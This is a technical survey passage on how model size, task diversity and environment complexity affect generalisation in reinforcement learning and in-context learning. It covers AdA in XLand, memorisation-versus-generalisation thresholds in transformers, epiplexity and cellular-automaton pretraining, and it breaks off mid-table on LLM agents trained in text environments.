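Cobbe and colleagues also varied the size of the network, using 500 training levels per game. They doubled or quadrupled the number of channels in each layer, which made the network about 4 or 16 times as large. The larger networks did significantly better on unseen levels, and they learned faster when the supply of levels was unlimited. A smaller and simpler network, of a kind often used for Atari games, almost completely failed to train.

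The larger networks did better on new levels, even though five hundred training levels are too few to prevent overfitting in most of these games. The gain varied from game to game. Since the experiment kept the number of levels fixed, it can't show whether larger networks benefit more from additional levels.

### An agent that experiments

Agents in Procgen have to succeed in a new level without practising there, whereas AdA, an agent from DeepMind, gets several attempts at a new task. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained it in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional space with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task combines a world (terrain and objects) with a game (a goal and a set of production rules), and some add a second player. When a yellow sphere and a black cube come near each other, for example, a production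 rule might replace both with a purple cube. Tasks with different production rules are different environments, because the same action has different consequences, although Bauer and colleagues call them all tasks.

The agent sees the world in first person and receives a description of the goal and of any production rules that the game does not hide. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets but the agent's memory does not. During training, AdA had one to six attempts at each task, and reinforcement learning used the rewards from all of them. AdA could therefore get more reward in total by using an early attempt to find out how the game worked. After training, any improvement from one attempt to the next is in-context learning.

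In one test task, AdA has to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right pair of objects, and another can make the task impossible by destroying objects AdA needs. In its first attempts, AdA tries different combinations and sometimes triggers the destructive rule. After finding the right pair, it collects those objects more efficiently in later attempts. With eight attempts, its final score is close to that of a version of AdA trained further on the test tasks.

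Extra attempts raised AdA's score on more than 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. Bauer and colleagues also gave 30 hand-made tasks to 100 people, and AdA improved with practice at about the same rate as the people did. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that requires using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. Kinds of task that the generator rarely produces can remain difficult, even when the space contains 10⁴⁰ tasks.

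### Model size, pool size and complexity

Bauer and colleagues varied the size of AdA's main network, a transformer, from 6 million to 265 million parameters. Larger networks scored higher on held-out tasks, and their advantage grew with the number of attempts. The advantage was also greater at the lower end of the score distribution, so a larger network helped AdA adapt to a wider range of tasks.

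This result depended on how training began. A 265-million-parameter network trained from scratch did much worse than one with 23 million parameters. It did better than the smaller network only if it spent the first 4 billion frames also learning to imitate a trained 23-million-parameter agent. Without this step, the experiment would have suggested that larger models are worse.

Bauer and colleagues tested the effect of the number of tasks by training models of two sizes on two pools of tasks. The smaller pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, for 200 million tasks, and the larger combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, for 25 billion. Models of both sizes did better on held-out tasks after training on the larger pool, and the larger model gained more. Bauer and colleagues infer that large models are "especially prone to overfitting" to a smaller pool.

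Even 200 million tasks could be too few, because they are combinations of only 50,000 games and 4,000 worlds. A model that has learned those games and worlds has seen every component of the tasks. Treating the 200 million combinations as independent samples would greatly overstate how much the agent can learn from them about new games.

The larger model's greater gain has two possible explanations, as these invented test scores show:

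| | Small pool | Large pool | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| Large model, if it makes better use of variety | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Large model, if a small pool harms it | 45 | 75 | 30 |

The larger model gains more in both cases, but a developer with a small pool would be better off with the small model only in the last row. The large model might have the larger generalisation gap even in the middle row. If it scored 95 in training and the small model scored 70, the gaps would be 35 and 20 points, although the large model is better at new tasks.

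The comparison is also limited because it involves only two model sizes, two pools and one training run for each combination. Bauer and colleagues plot the scores on a logarithmic scale that stretches differences near the maximum, so a rise from 80% to 85% looks nearly three times as large as one from 50% to 55%. Since larger models score higher, some of their extra gain may come from the scale.

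Bauer and colleagues trained models on two equally large sets of tasks, one more complex than the other. Tasks on flat ground, for example, are easier on average than tasks on varied terrain. Increasing the size of the model helped less with the simpler set, and they conclude that low complexity can limit the benefit of size. However, they tested each model on the kind of tasks it had trained on, so the models trained on simpler tasks may just have had less room to improve.

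### Does the interaction hold?

Later experiments support the view that larger models need more varied training to benefit fully from their size. They give only mixed support to the stronger claim that large models do worse than small ones when there are few environments. None of the experiments below repeats AdA's design, which varies both model size and the number of tasks and tests on unseen tasks.

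The clearest support comes from world models, networks that predict the next image and reward in a game from what has happened so far. Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, trained them on recordings of 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps (about two hours of play) per game. Each model first learned a single game. Enlarging the model from about 6 million to 300 million parameters improved its predictions on held-out recordings in 12 games, made little difference in 6, and eventually made predictions worse in another 6. The remaining two games, Pong and Qbert, showed double descent.

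Amidar, a maze game, was one of the six games where larger models did worse. Models with four or more layers fitted the training recordings almost perfectly, but those with 8 to 12 layers predicted held-out recordings best. Agents that practised inside a 12-layer model also did better in the real game than agents that practised inside a 48-layer one.

Kim then trained models with up to 1.2 billion parameters on all 26 games together. Once a model was large enough to fit the training data, making it larger never worsened its predictions in any game. But the joint models had 26 times as much data as the single-game models, which might explain this result even if variety had no benefit. They were also wider and had at most 24 layers, whereas the single-game models had up to 96, so the two experiments don't match exactly.

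A smaller experiment held the total amount of data at 100,000 frames. With Amidar alone, the error on held-out recordings rose sharply between 12 and 24 layers. When Kim replaced half of the Amidar frames with frames from Assault, a shooting game, the error on Amidar kept falling up to 48 layers and rose only at 96. Replacing them with frames from Gopher, another game on which larger models did worse, delayed the rise much less. Adding a second game can therefore reduce overfitting in a large model even when it leaves less data from the first, but the benefit depends on which games are combined. Kim calls these results preliminary because they cover only two pairs of games.

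A model trained on one game predicted that game better than a model of the same size trained on all 26, which is a form of negative transfer. All these tests used new recordings of games the models had trained on, so they didn't measure how well the models would predict an unfamiliar game.

Experiments with a simulated robot arm suggest something similar. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) trained networks of many sizes on 10, 25 or 50 tasks and counted dormant neurons, which contribute almost nothing to the output. Having many of them can be a sign that a network is losing its ability to learn. Larger networks had a larger share of dormant neurons when trained on 10 tasks, but networks of every size had almost none when trained on 50. Larger networks still did better on the 10 training tasks, though, and McLean and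 colleagues didn't test the networks on new tasks.

*Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026) also measured how model size affects performance in the training environments. Performance improved substantially between 32 million and 308 million parameters and levelled off at 736 million. Memory limits forced the researchers to train the largest model with smaller batches, so the levelling-off may have little to do with model size.

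*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides evidence against the stronger claim. Its models learned from recorded attempts at tasks in a simulated warehouse. With the set of training tasks fixed, adding more recordings improved training performance, but test performance levelled off. Increasing the model's size from 116,000 to 6.2 million parameters improved both training and test performance. Like the larger networks in Procgen, the larger models did better on new tasks without training on a wider set of tasks. All these models are tiny by current standards, so a much larger one might still have overfitted.

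In value-based reinforcement learning, small networks can overfit more than large ones for a reason that has little to do with memory. The network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s. Training moves this estimate towards the target

r + γ Q̄(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and Q̄ is a delayed copy of the network itself. The network thus produces part of the answer it learns from. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, compared the error on training steps with the error on held-out steps. For a simulated humanoid learning to crawl, larger networks had lower errors on both. In small networks, using more examples for each update reduced the training error but could increase the held-out error.

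Fu and colleagues argue that a small network can't correct its estimate for one situation without disturbing its estimates for others, so it produces poor targets. They checked this by training a second network to reproduce the first network's targets, without letting the second affect those targets. When the first network was small, the second had a high held-out error whatever its own size. When the first was large, even a smaller second network could learn its targets quite well, so the main cause of the overfitting was the quality of the targets. These experiments used held-out steps from the same task, so they explain why a larger network may learn one task more reliably, but they don't show whether it will cope with a new environment.

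## How task variety moves a model from memorising to learning in context

AdA gets better at an unfamiliar task with practice, but it is hard to tell how much it relies on remembered tasks, because nobody can calculate how well an ideal agent would do in XLand. Linear regression is simple enough for such a calculation. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of regression examples and compared them with two ideal learners, one that has memorised the training tasks and one that is prepared for any task.

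### Two ways to read the same examples

Each task is a hidden vector w of d weights. The transformer sees pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, where each x is a random input with d components and

y = w·x + noise.

It then has to predict y for the next x. All the pairs in a sequence come from the same w. Before training, the researchers draw M weight vectors from a normal distribution, and every training sequence uses one of them, with fresh inputs and noise. They call M the task diversity. (By the behavioural measure these are different environments, but the literature calls them tasks.)

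The training loss is lowest for a model that knows the M vectors and uses the examples to work out which one is in play. Its estimate is a Bayesian average,

ŵ = Σ p_i w_i, with p_i proportional to exp( −Σ_j (y_j − w_i·x_j)² / 2σ² ),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Each known task counts for more the better it fits the examples. If w could instead be any draw from the normal distribution, the best estimate would be ridge regression,

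ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs so far and y lists their answers. This is least squares with a penalty on large weights, and the M training tasks don't appear in it.

Take a single weight, a noise variance of 0.25 and two training tasks, w = 1 and w = −1. Suppose that every example has x = 1 and that the noise happens to be zero. The two methods then estimate w as follows:

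| Examples seen | 1 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task, w = 0.3: Bayesian average | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New task, w = 0.3: ridge regression | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Training task, w = 1: Bayesian average | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Training task, w = 1: ridge regression | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

On the new task, more examples move the Bayesian average closer to 1, which is wrong but fits them better than −1, the only other value it allows. On the training task, the average gives the right answer after one example, while ridge regression is still slightly off after sixteen. Ridge regression is therefore right for new tasks but suboptimal on the training tasks, so a model that only minimised its training loss would never settle on it.

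### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on tasks with eight weights and up to 16 examples per sequence. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer did as well as the Bayesian average on those tasks but poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression, and with 32,768 tasks it did about as well as ridge regression on new tasks.

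With 32,768 training tasks, the Bayesian average was still much worse than ridge regression on new tasks, though the two methods would eventually agree with enough tasks to cover the space of possible ones. The transformer had moved away from the solution with the lowest training loss. It had also done more than remember the training tasks imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues blurred each training task into a cloud of similar ones, using the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still beat the blurred average.

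To locate the threshold, the researchers trained the transformer on more sequences from the same tasks. The standard run had 128 million sequences, or about 7,800 per task when there were 16,384 tasks. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra training made the model specialise, as expected, and its predictions moved towards the Bayesian average. Above the threshold, extra training moved them closer to those of ridge regression.

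The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of weights per task doubled, from about 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 weights to 2¹⁶ for 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the task space grows exponentially with the number of weights, so the transformer needs far fewer tasks than it would take to cover the space.

Larger networks can need more tasks. A transformer with four layers, each half as wide, had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. Widening the eight-layer network had no effect on the threshold. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also worsened performance. A low threshold means that fewer tasks are enough for further training to push the model towards the general solution, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will be good at new tasks.

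Training on a wider variety of tasks can make a model less accurate on those tasks, depending on how the model learns. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) divides a fixed number of training prompts among 24 to 192 tasks. With more tasks, a kernel method (which works with fixed features) improved on new tasks but became less accurate on the training tasks. For a model that learned its own features, the main effect was better performance on new tasks.

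### An exact result for linear attention

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated the transition for a much simpler network. It has a single attention layer without the usual normalisation, and its prediction is linear in about d² trainable numbers. They let d become very large while the ratio κ = M/d stays fixed. The gap is the error on new tasks minus the error on fresh examples of the training tasks. With long sequences and plenty of them, it is

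gap = (1 − κ)(1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) if κ < 1, and 0 if κ > 1.

Here ρ is the variance of the noise, and c is the number of training sequences divided by d times the sequence length. Without noise, the answers have variance 1 and the gap is 1 − κ. With 25 tasks in 100 dimensions, the gap is 0.75, the share of directions that the training tasks don't cover. The gap closes when there are just enough weight vectors to span the space, the same condition that Tripuraneni and colleagues need for linear tasks. With shorter sequences, the gap remains at κ = 1 and shrinks in proportion to 1/κ when κ is large.

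By this formula, tasks with eight weights would need about eight training tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues found a threshold of 16,000 or more. The two thresholds measure different things, because linear attention can't represent the Bayesian average, whose weights are exponential in the squared errors. As Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) point out in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, it therefore can't later switch from the general solution to the memorised one. A deep transformer can, so it needs enough tasks both to learn the general solution and to keep it.

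Lu and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers, and the gap approached zero even before κ reached 1. But at that point these transformers had only a few hundred different sequences per task, while the one Raventós and colleagues trained on 64 tasks had two million per task.

### Too many tasks to store, or too slow to store them?

A transformer may abandon the solution with the lowest training loss because it has no room for so many tasks. The two transformers of Raventós and colleagues have roughly 1.6 million and 0.2 million weights, counting only their layers. At their thresholds, both have between about 48 and 96 weights per task, as expected if capacity set the limit. However, at 3.5 bits per weight, even 48 weights can store about 20 bits for each of the eight numbers that define a task, which is far more precision than the noisy examples require. If capacity is the limit, it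 is probably because comparing the examples with thousands of stored tasks also takes weights.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, found a case where capacity did not limit memorisation. Their training set has K random items, each with one of two labels. Each sequence shows 100 labelled items, then repeats one without its label, which the network must predict. The network can remember the label from training or look it up in the sequence, but only looking it up works for new items. The network memorised labels when K was far below 10,000 and learned to look them up when K was far above it.

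In their simplified version of the network, one part memorises labels and another looks them up, and the answer depends on the sum of their outputs. The second part has two adjustable numbers. β controls how sharply attention picks out the matching item, and w controls how much the label found there counts. Early in training, they change at the rates

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) w e^β and dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w),

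where N is the number of labelled items in the sequence. The factor c₁ is the average probability that the memorising part still gives to the wrong label, and c₂ is another number between 0 and 1 that depends on that part. At first c₁ is about a half. As the memorising part improves, c₁ falls towards zero and the other part stops learning, because there is little error left to correct. The factor e^β makes β grow slowly for a long time and then very fast. Looking up therefore either takes off before the labels are memorised or never does. Near the threshold, networks that differed only in their random starting weights ended up one way or the other, with few in between.

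Nguyen and Reddy measured how long the memorising part of the network takes to learn on its own. For sets of 500 to 50,000 items, the time grew as K^0.7, where K is the number of items, and they saw no sign that the network was reaching its capacity. The time needed to learn to look labels up is proportional to the sequence length, N, and doesn't depend on K. The two times are equal when K is proportional to N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43. In the full network, the threshold value of K at which the model switches from memorising to looking labels up grew as N^1.41. Doubling the sequence length therefore raises the threshold about 2.7 times, which would be hard to explain if the threshold were just the number of labels the network can hold.

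### Fit against complexity

A third account predicts which solution a network will use without looking at its internal parts. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, treat training as a comparison between the memorising and the general solution. After t training steps on M tasks, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

γ t^(1−α) ΔL(M) − ΔC(M).

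ΔL is how much memorising lowers the average training loss, and ΔC is how much more complex the memorising solution is. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each solution needs, then raising the compressed size to a power β. They obtain the constants α, β and γ by fitting the formula to trained networks.

Adding tasks favours the general solution because the memorising solution has to store more tasks and its advantage in training loss shrinks. More training on the same tasks adds to the evidence for memorising without increasing the complexity penalty, so the evidence eventually outweighs the preference for simplicity. With only three fitted constants, the formula explained on average 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions in linear regression. Networks with wider feedforward layers memorised more, which the formula reproduces with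 a smaller complexity penalty.

Under the formula, more training should favour memorising as long as memorising lowers the training loss at all. This conflicts with the finding that, above the threshold, more training leads only towards ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues report that a network trained to infer the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws moved slowly towards the memorising solution, even with many urns in the training set. The setting is different, so this doesn't directly refute the regression result, but a similarly slow drift could have been too small to see in the longest regression runs, which lasted 2 million steps.

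Setting the odds to even gives the time at which memorising takes over:

t = ( ΔC / (γ ΔL) )^(1/(1−α)).

If α were one half, for example, doubling the ratio of ΔC to ΔL would quadruple the time to takeover. In the urn experiment, this time grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks. With enough tasks, ΔL becomes so small that the takeover may not happen within any realistic training run, and a developer could then hardly tell lasting generalisation from a very long temporary phase.

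### Why generalisation can be temporary

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence that speed and capacity both matter, at different thresholds. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from K Markov chains, each with ten states, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The network can predict the next state from what followed earlier occurrences of the current state, which works for any chain. It can also identify which training chain produced the sequence and use that chain's memorised probabilities, which requires a shorter sequence but fails on new chains.

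| Training chains | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | The network memorises the chains without first learning the general method |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It learns the general method, then memorises the chains and gets worse on new ones |
| More than about 7,000 | It learns the general method and should keep it |

The first threshold depends on how quickly the network learns the general method and how quickly it memorises. When Gibson and colleagues slowed learning in the part of the network that implements the general method, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose tenfold.

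The second threshold is an extrapolation, because no experiment can run long enough to show that a network will never memorise. Gibson and colleagues measured how long the general method lasted before the training loss fell below the lowest value that method can reach. This time grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², which puts the threshold at about 7,000. Extrapolating from the share of chains the network had memorised gave about 5,000 instead. They think the threshold reflects a limit on turning a recognised chain into the right probabilities. In a stripped-down network, removing one layer from the part that does this lowered the corresponding threshold tenfold, whereas adding a layer to the part that encodes the sequence made almost no difference.

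Between the thresholds, the model generalises only temporarily. It learns the general method first because that is quicker to learn, then overfits in the ordinary way, switching to a memorised solution that fits the training data better. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds the same division in a simplified model, where test loss rises during training when there are few tasks and falls throughout when there are many.

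Cagnetta and Christensen calculated how much data the switch takes. Their documents each come from one of M topics, and a topic is a set of probabilities for V words. A general solution estimates the probability of a word from the t words so far as

(number of times the word has appeared + 1) / (t + V).

The amount of training data needed to learn this rule doesn't depend on M. To specialise, a model has to learn M(V − 1) separate probabilities, so even an ideal learner has an excess loss of about M(V − 1) divided by twice the number of training words. With 512 topics and 32 words, the excess falls to 0.01 nats after about 800,000 training words. Ten times as many topics would take ten times as many training words, so the period in which the general rule does better gets longer as topics are added. Transformers trained on such documents followed these predictions closely, although the theory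 has no constants fitted to their results.

However, a model can memorise the training set without losing the general method. In Nguyen and Reddy's simplified network, the ability to look up labels in the context faded only when the part responsible for it had a heavier weight penalty than the rest. Once the network has memorised the labels, that part hardly lowers the loss, so the penalty gradually shrinks its weights.

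### When more tasks make things worse

So far, the new tasks have come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, extended the linear-attention calculation to training and test tasks that differ in which directions of w vary most. A rough measure of the mismatch takes the variance of the test tasks in each direction, divides it by the variance of the training tasks there, and averages the ratios. Suppose that there are two directions and that the training tasks have a variance of 1.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second:

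| Variance of the test tasks | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| 1.8 and 0.2 (same as training) | 1.00 |
| 0.2 and 1.8 (reversed) | 4.56 |
| 2.0 and 0 (only the first direction) | 0.56 |

The measure that Letey and colleagues derive also accounts for noise and the limited number of tasks and examples. It ranked the test distributions by a two-layer transformer's error almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.96 for the rough measure.

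Adding training tasks can increase the error if the test tasks vary mainly in directions that were weak in training, presumably because the model learns more precisely that those directions rarely matter. Training on the same distribution as the test tasks is also not always best. With few training tasks, it can be better to concentrate them more heavily on the strongest directions, so that the model learns those well instead of learning all directions badly. The advantage fades once there are enough tasks to learn the weaker directions too.

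Training tasks may also not need to match the test distribution if they vary in the right way. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces that tasks come from, and shows that such diversity can enable a model to generalise to tasks that the training distribution would never produce.

### From small transformers to language models

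These thresholds don't carry over to language models. Among these small networks alone, they range from 94 to over 16,000, depending on the problem, the network and the definition. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide text into tasks, so we can't tell whether a language model's training data lie above or below a threshold. Language models also see mostly fresh text, whereas Lu and colleagues assume repeated training on a fixed set of sequences. Nguyen and Reddy note that a large model may contain many competing parts, and that natural tasks often don't separate cleanly into memorising and generalising.

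An agent in a new environment also has to find informative examples by acting, a difficulty these experiments leave out because the regression transformer is given such examples whatever it predicts.

The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over to other settings than the numbers. More tasks favoured the general method in every setting where the test tasks resembled the training tasks, and long training on a fixed set often favoured memorisation. Larger networks often needed more tasks before the general method lasted, consistent with AdA's larger model gaining more from the larger task pool. In the experiments that tracked performance during training, performance on new tasks declined while the training loss was still improving. A developer can watch for the same decline on held-out tasks without knowing where the threshold is. For the smaller regression transformer, the best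 time to stop training came later as tasks were added, roughly in proportion to M^0.47, where M is the number of training tasks, for up to 1,024 tasks.

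## Complexity inside a single environment

These experiments varied the number of tasks but kept the tasks about equally complex. A developer can also keep the number fixed and make one environment more complex. Whether this helps depends on the kind of complexity. For example, television static is much harder to predict than a test card, but there is little to learn from either.

### Noise, patterns and structure

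Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of how much there is to learn. Epiplexity is the structural information that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and find the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with the help of its predictions. The two parts of the minimum are

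S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[ log₂ 1/P*(X) ],

where S_T is the epiplexity and H_T, the time-bounded entropy, is what remains unpredictable to this observer.

For a million coin flips, the best program is very short and assigns equal probability to every outcome, so the epiplexity is tiny and the entropy is a million bits. For a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1, both are tiny. Epiplexity is high only when a long program saves more bits in encoding the data than its length adds.

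Ordinary Shannon entropy puts no limit on the observer's computing power. The difference shows up in elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight combinations, so eight bits specify the rule. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict, from a row of 64 cells, the row 48 steps later. Under every rule, the starting row determines the later row, so the later row's Shannon entropy given the starting row is zero.

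| Rule | Behaviour | Shannon entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | 0 | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | 0 | Near the maximum | Low |
| 54 | Complex | 0 | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so 48 steps only shift the row sideways. The model learned this quickly but made no progress on rule 30. Rule 54 produces shapes that travel along the row and collide, and the model's loss on it kept falling slowly as training went on. Each rule fits in eight bits, so the length of an environment's code is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it.

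Epiplexity also depends on how much computation the observer can do. In another experiment with rule 54, some models predicted the final row directly and others worked out the intermediate rows first. Beyond a certain amount of computation, working out the intermediate rows became the better method. The best program was then just the short rule applied repeatedly, and measured epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be uncommon with natural data, where more computation usually reveals more structure.

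*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) found something similar for model size. The epiplexity of problems that language models had written for other models to solve first rose and then fell as the solving model grew. A larger model may therefore learn less from an environment that is rich for a medium-sized one.

### Measuring it from a training run

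Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity from a neural network's training. The simplest estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level, which also served to estimate the information in the Pythia models:

S ≈ Σ_i [ log₂ 1/P_i(z_i) − log₂ 1/P_final(z_i) ].

Here P_i is the model just before it trains on token z_i. Suppose the loss starts at 1 bit per token. On pure noise it stays there, and the estimate is zero. On a repeating pattern it might fall linearly to zero within 1,000 tokens, which gives 500 bits. On a structured process it might fall linearly from 1 to 0.5 over a million tokens, which gives 250,000 bits.

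This estimate is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another. Finzi and colleagues also use a stricter method. They train a student model on text generated by a teacher model and add up how far the two models' predictions differ at each step. This takes 2 to 10 times as long as the simple estimate. The simple estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods rank data sets similarly.

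An experiment with chess gives some evidence that epiplexity is related to transfer. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same games written in two ways, with the final position either after the moves or before them. When the position comes first, the model has to work out how the game could have led there. Games written in that order were harder to predict, as measured by time-bounded entropy, and had higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, both groups of models did about equally well on chess puzzles, but those trained with the position first were significantly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

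Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee transfer to any particular task. It measures how much structure a model extracts, whatever that structure is about. A model might learn a great deal about the collisions in rule 54 and still be no better at online shopping. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (2026) similarly objects that epiplexity estimates are computed before anyone has specified the later task, so a further argument is needed to connect them to performance on it.

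### Choosing data by epiplexity

In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) used the estimate to choose training text. They trained separate models on five sources, such as GitHub and Wikipedia. Sources with higher epiplexity tended to give better average results on seven language tests, but the correlation of 0.88 is based on only five sources.

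Their selection method repeatedly fits a curve to the loss on each source. It uses these curves to predict how much epiplexity further tokens from each source would add, then draws more text from the sources with the highest predictions. The table gives average percentage accuracy on ten language tests. ADO is an earlier selection method that favours sources on which the loss is falling quickly.

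| Model size | No selection | ADO | Selection by epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 38.7 | 39.4 | 39.5 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 42.2 | 42.8 | 43.3 |

The gain over ADO is negligible for the small model and half a point for the larger one. One rich source can be better than a mixture. On the Pile, an older text collection, Su and colleagues found that training only on the largest source, a set of web pages, worked better than using ADO to select from all 17 sources.

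They also trained a text generator to produce data for a second model, and compared three rewards. Rewarding text that was easy to predict made the generator repeat itself constantly, while rewarding learning on the current batch alone made its text drift towards noise. Rewarding epiplexity, measured over everything generated so far, avoided both problems.

But avoiding them made little difference to later performance. After fine-tuning on seven language tasks, the second model averaged 76.7 with the epiplexity reward, 76.0 with text from an untrained copy of the generator and 73.9 with no generated text. The differences between generators were small compared with the variation between runs, so most of the benefit seems to come from extra training on any generated text.

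### Training on cellular automata

In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether a model learns more from a single complex source than from a simple one. They trained many copies of GPT-2, a small language model, each on one elementary cellular automaton, which is in effect an environment that the model observes but cannot act on. They then froze each network and trained only new input and output layers on other tasks. These tasks included chess move prediction, Nim (a game of removing objects from heaps), and puzzles in which shapes change colour, rotate and move.

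Training on more complex automata generally led to better results. The correlation between an automaton's complexity and the model's later performance was 0.73 for easy puzzles, 0.39 for hard ones, 0.44 for chess and 0.63 for Nim. For the puzzles and Nim, performance means how quickly the model reached a fixed accuracy. On the puzzles, models trained on complex or chaotic rules did better on average than those trained on uniform or periodic ones, and at chess, models trained on complex rules did best. A few chaotic rules, such as 105 and 150, led to poor results on chess and the hard puzzles.

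Zhang and colleagues suggest that those rules are too random to learn from, but this can't be the whole explanation, because most of the benefit did not require difficult prediction. Models trained to predict only the next row transferred better than models trained to predict five rows ahead, and a table with eight entries gives the next row under any rule, chaotic or not. The models trained on complex rules apparently learned something more elaborate than the table, since they attended more to earlier rows, which the table doesn't use. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this more elaborate solution is what transfers. When they shuffled the rows, so that each row was as complex as before but the sequence no longer followed the rule, the models took much longer to learn the easy puzzles.

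Zhang and colleagues also trained networks of three sizes, from 67,000 to 708 million parameters, on rule 110, another complex rule. The larger networks reached a lower loss on new data with fewer tokens. This is consistent with AdA, whose larger versions gained less from their size on simpler tasks. The paper does not report whether size also improved transfer from rule 110.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to ordinary language models in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. In a neural cellular automaton, a small neural network computes each cell's next value. Their automata have a 12-by-12 grid with ten possible values per cell, and every training sequence uses a new network with random weights. They trained the language model first on 164 million tokens of these sequences and then on normal text.

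For models with up to 3 billion parameters, this preparation generally lowered the final perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 4 to 6% on web text, mathematics and code. It also worked better than preparation on 1.6 billion tokens of natural text. Reasoning improved less. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

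Lee and colleagues measured complexity by how far the gzip program could compress a sequence. The automata that best prepared models for web text produced sequences that shrank to no less than half their size. Simpler automata, whose sequences shrank to 30–40%, worked best for code. Code compresses to about 32% and web text to 60–70%, so the best complexity seems to depend on what the model will learn next. Automata with only two possible values per cell continued to help as the amount of data grew, but the benefit levelled off with ten or fifteen values.

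Every sequence in these experiments follows a different rule, so the results don't establish what one complex environment can teach. The model has to infer the rule from the sequence itself, much as the regression transformers had to infer a new task. The comparison between gzip levels does show that complexity matters when the rules already vary. But noise counts as the most complex data under gzip, so this measure can't separate structure from randomness, which epiplexity is meant to do.

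### Four text environments

Unlike these models, agents have to act. *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, from a team at Meta, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with reinforcement learning in one environment at a time and tested it in the others. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld (a household simulator), SciWorld (a simulated laboratory), and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck).

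The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so the team prepared two starting models. The lightly trained model had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, and the warmed-up model had supervised fine-tuning on recorded attempts from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. The table shows the warmed-up model's success rates, in per cent, before and after 150 steps of reinforcement learning. Rates in brackets are for the environment it trained in.

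| Trained in | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Average drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting model) | | | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 | |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | (38.2) | 2.2 |
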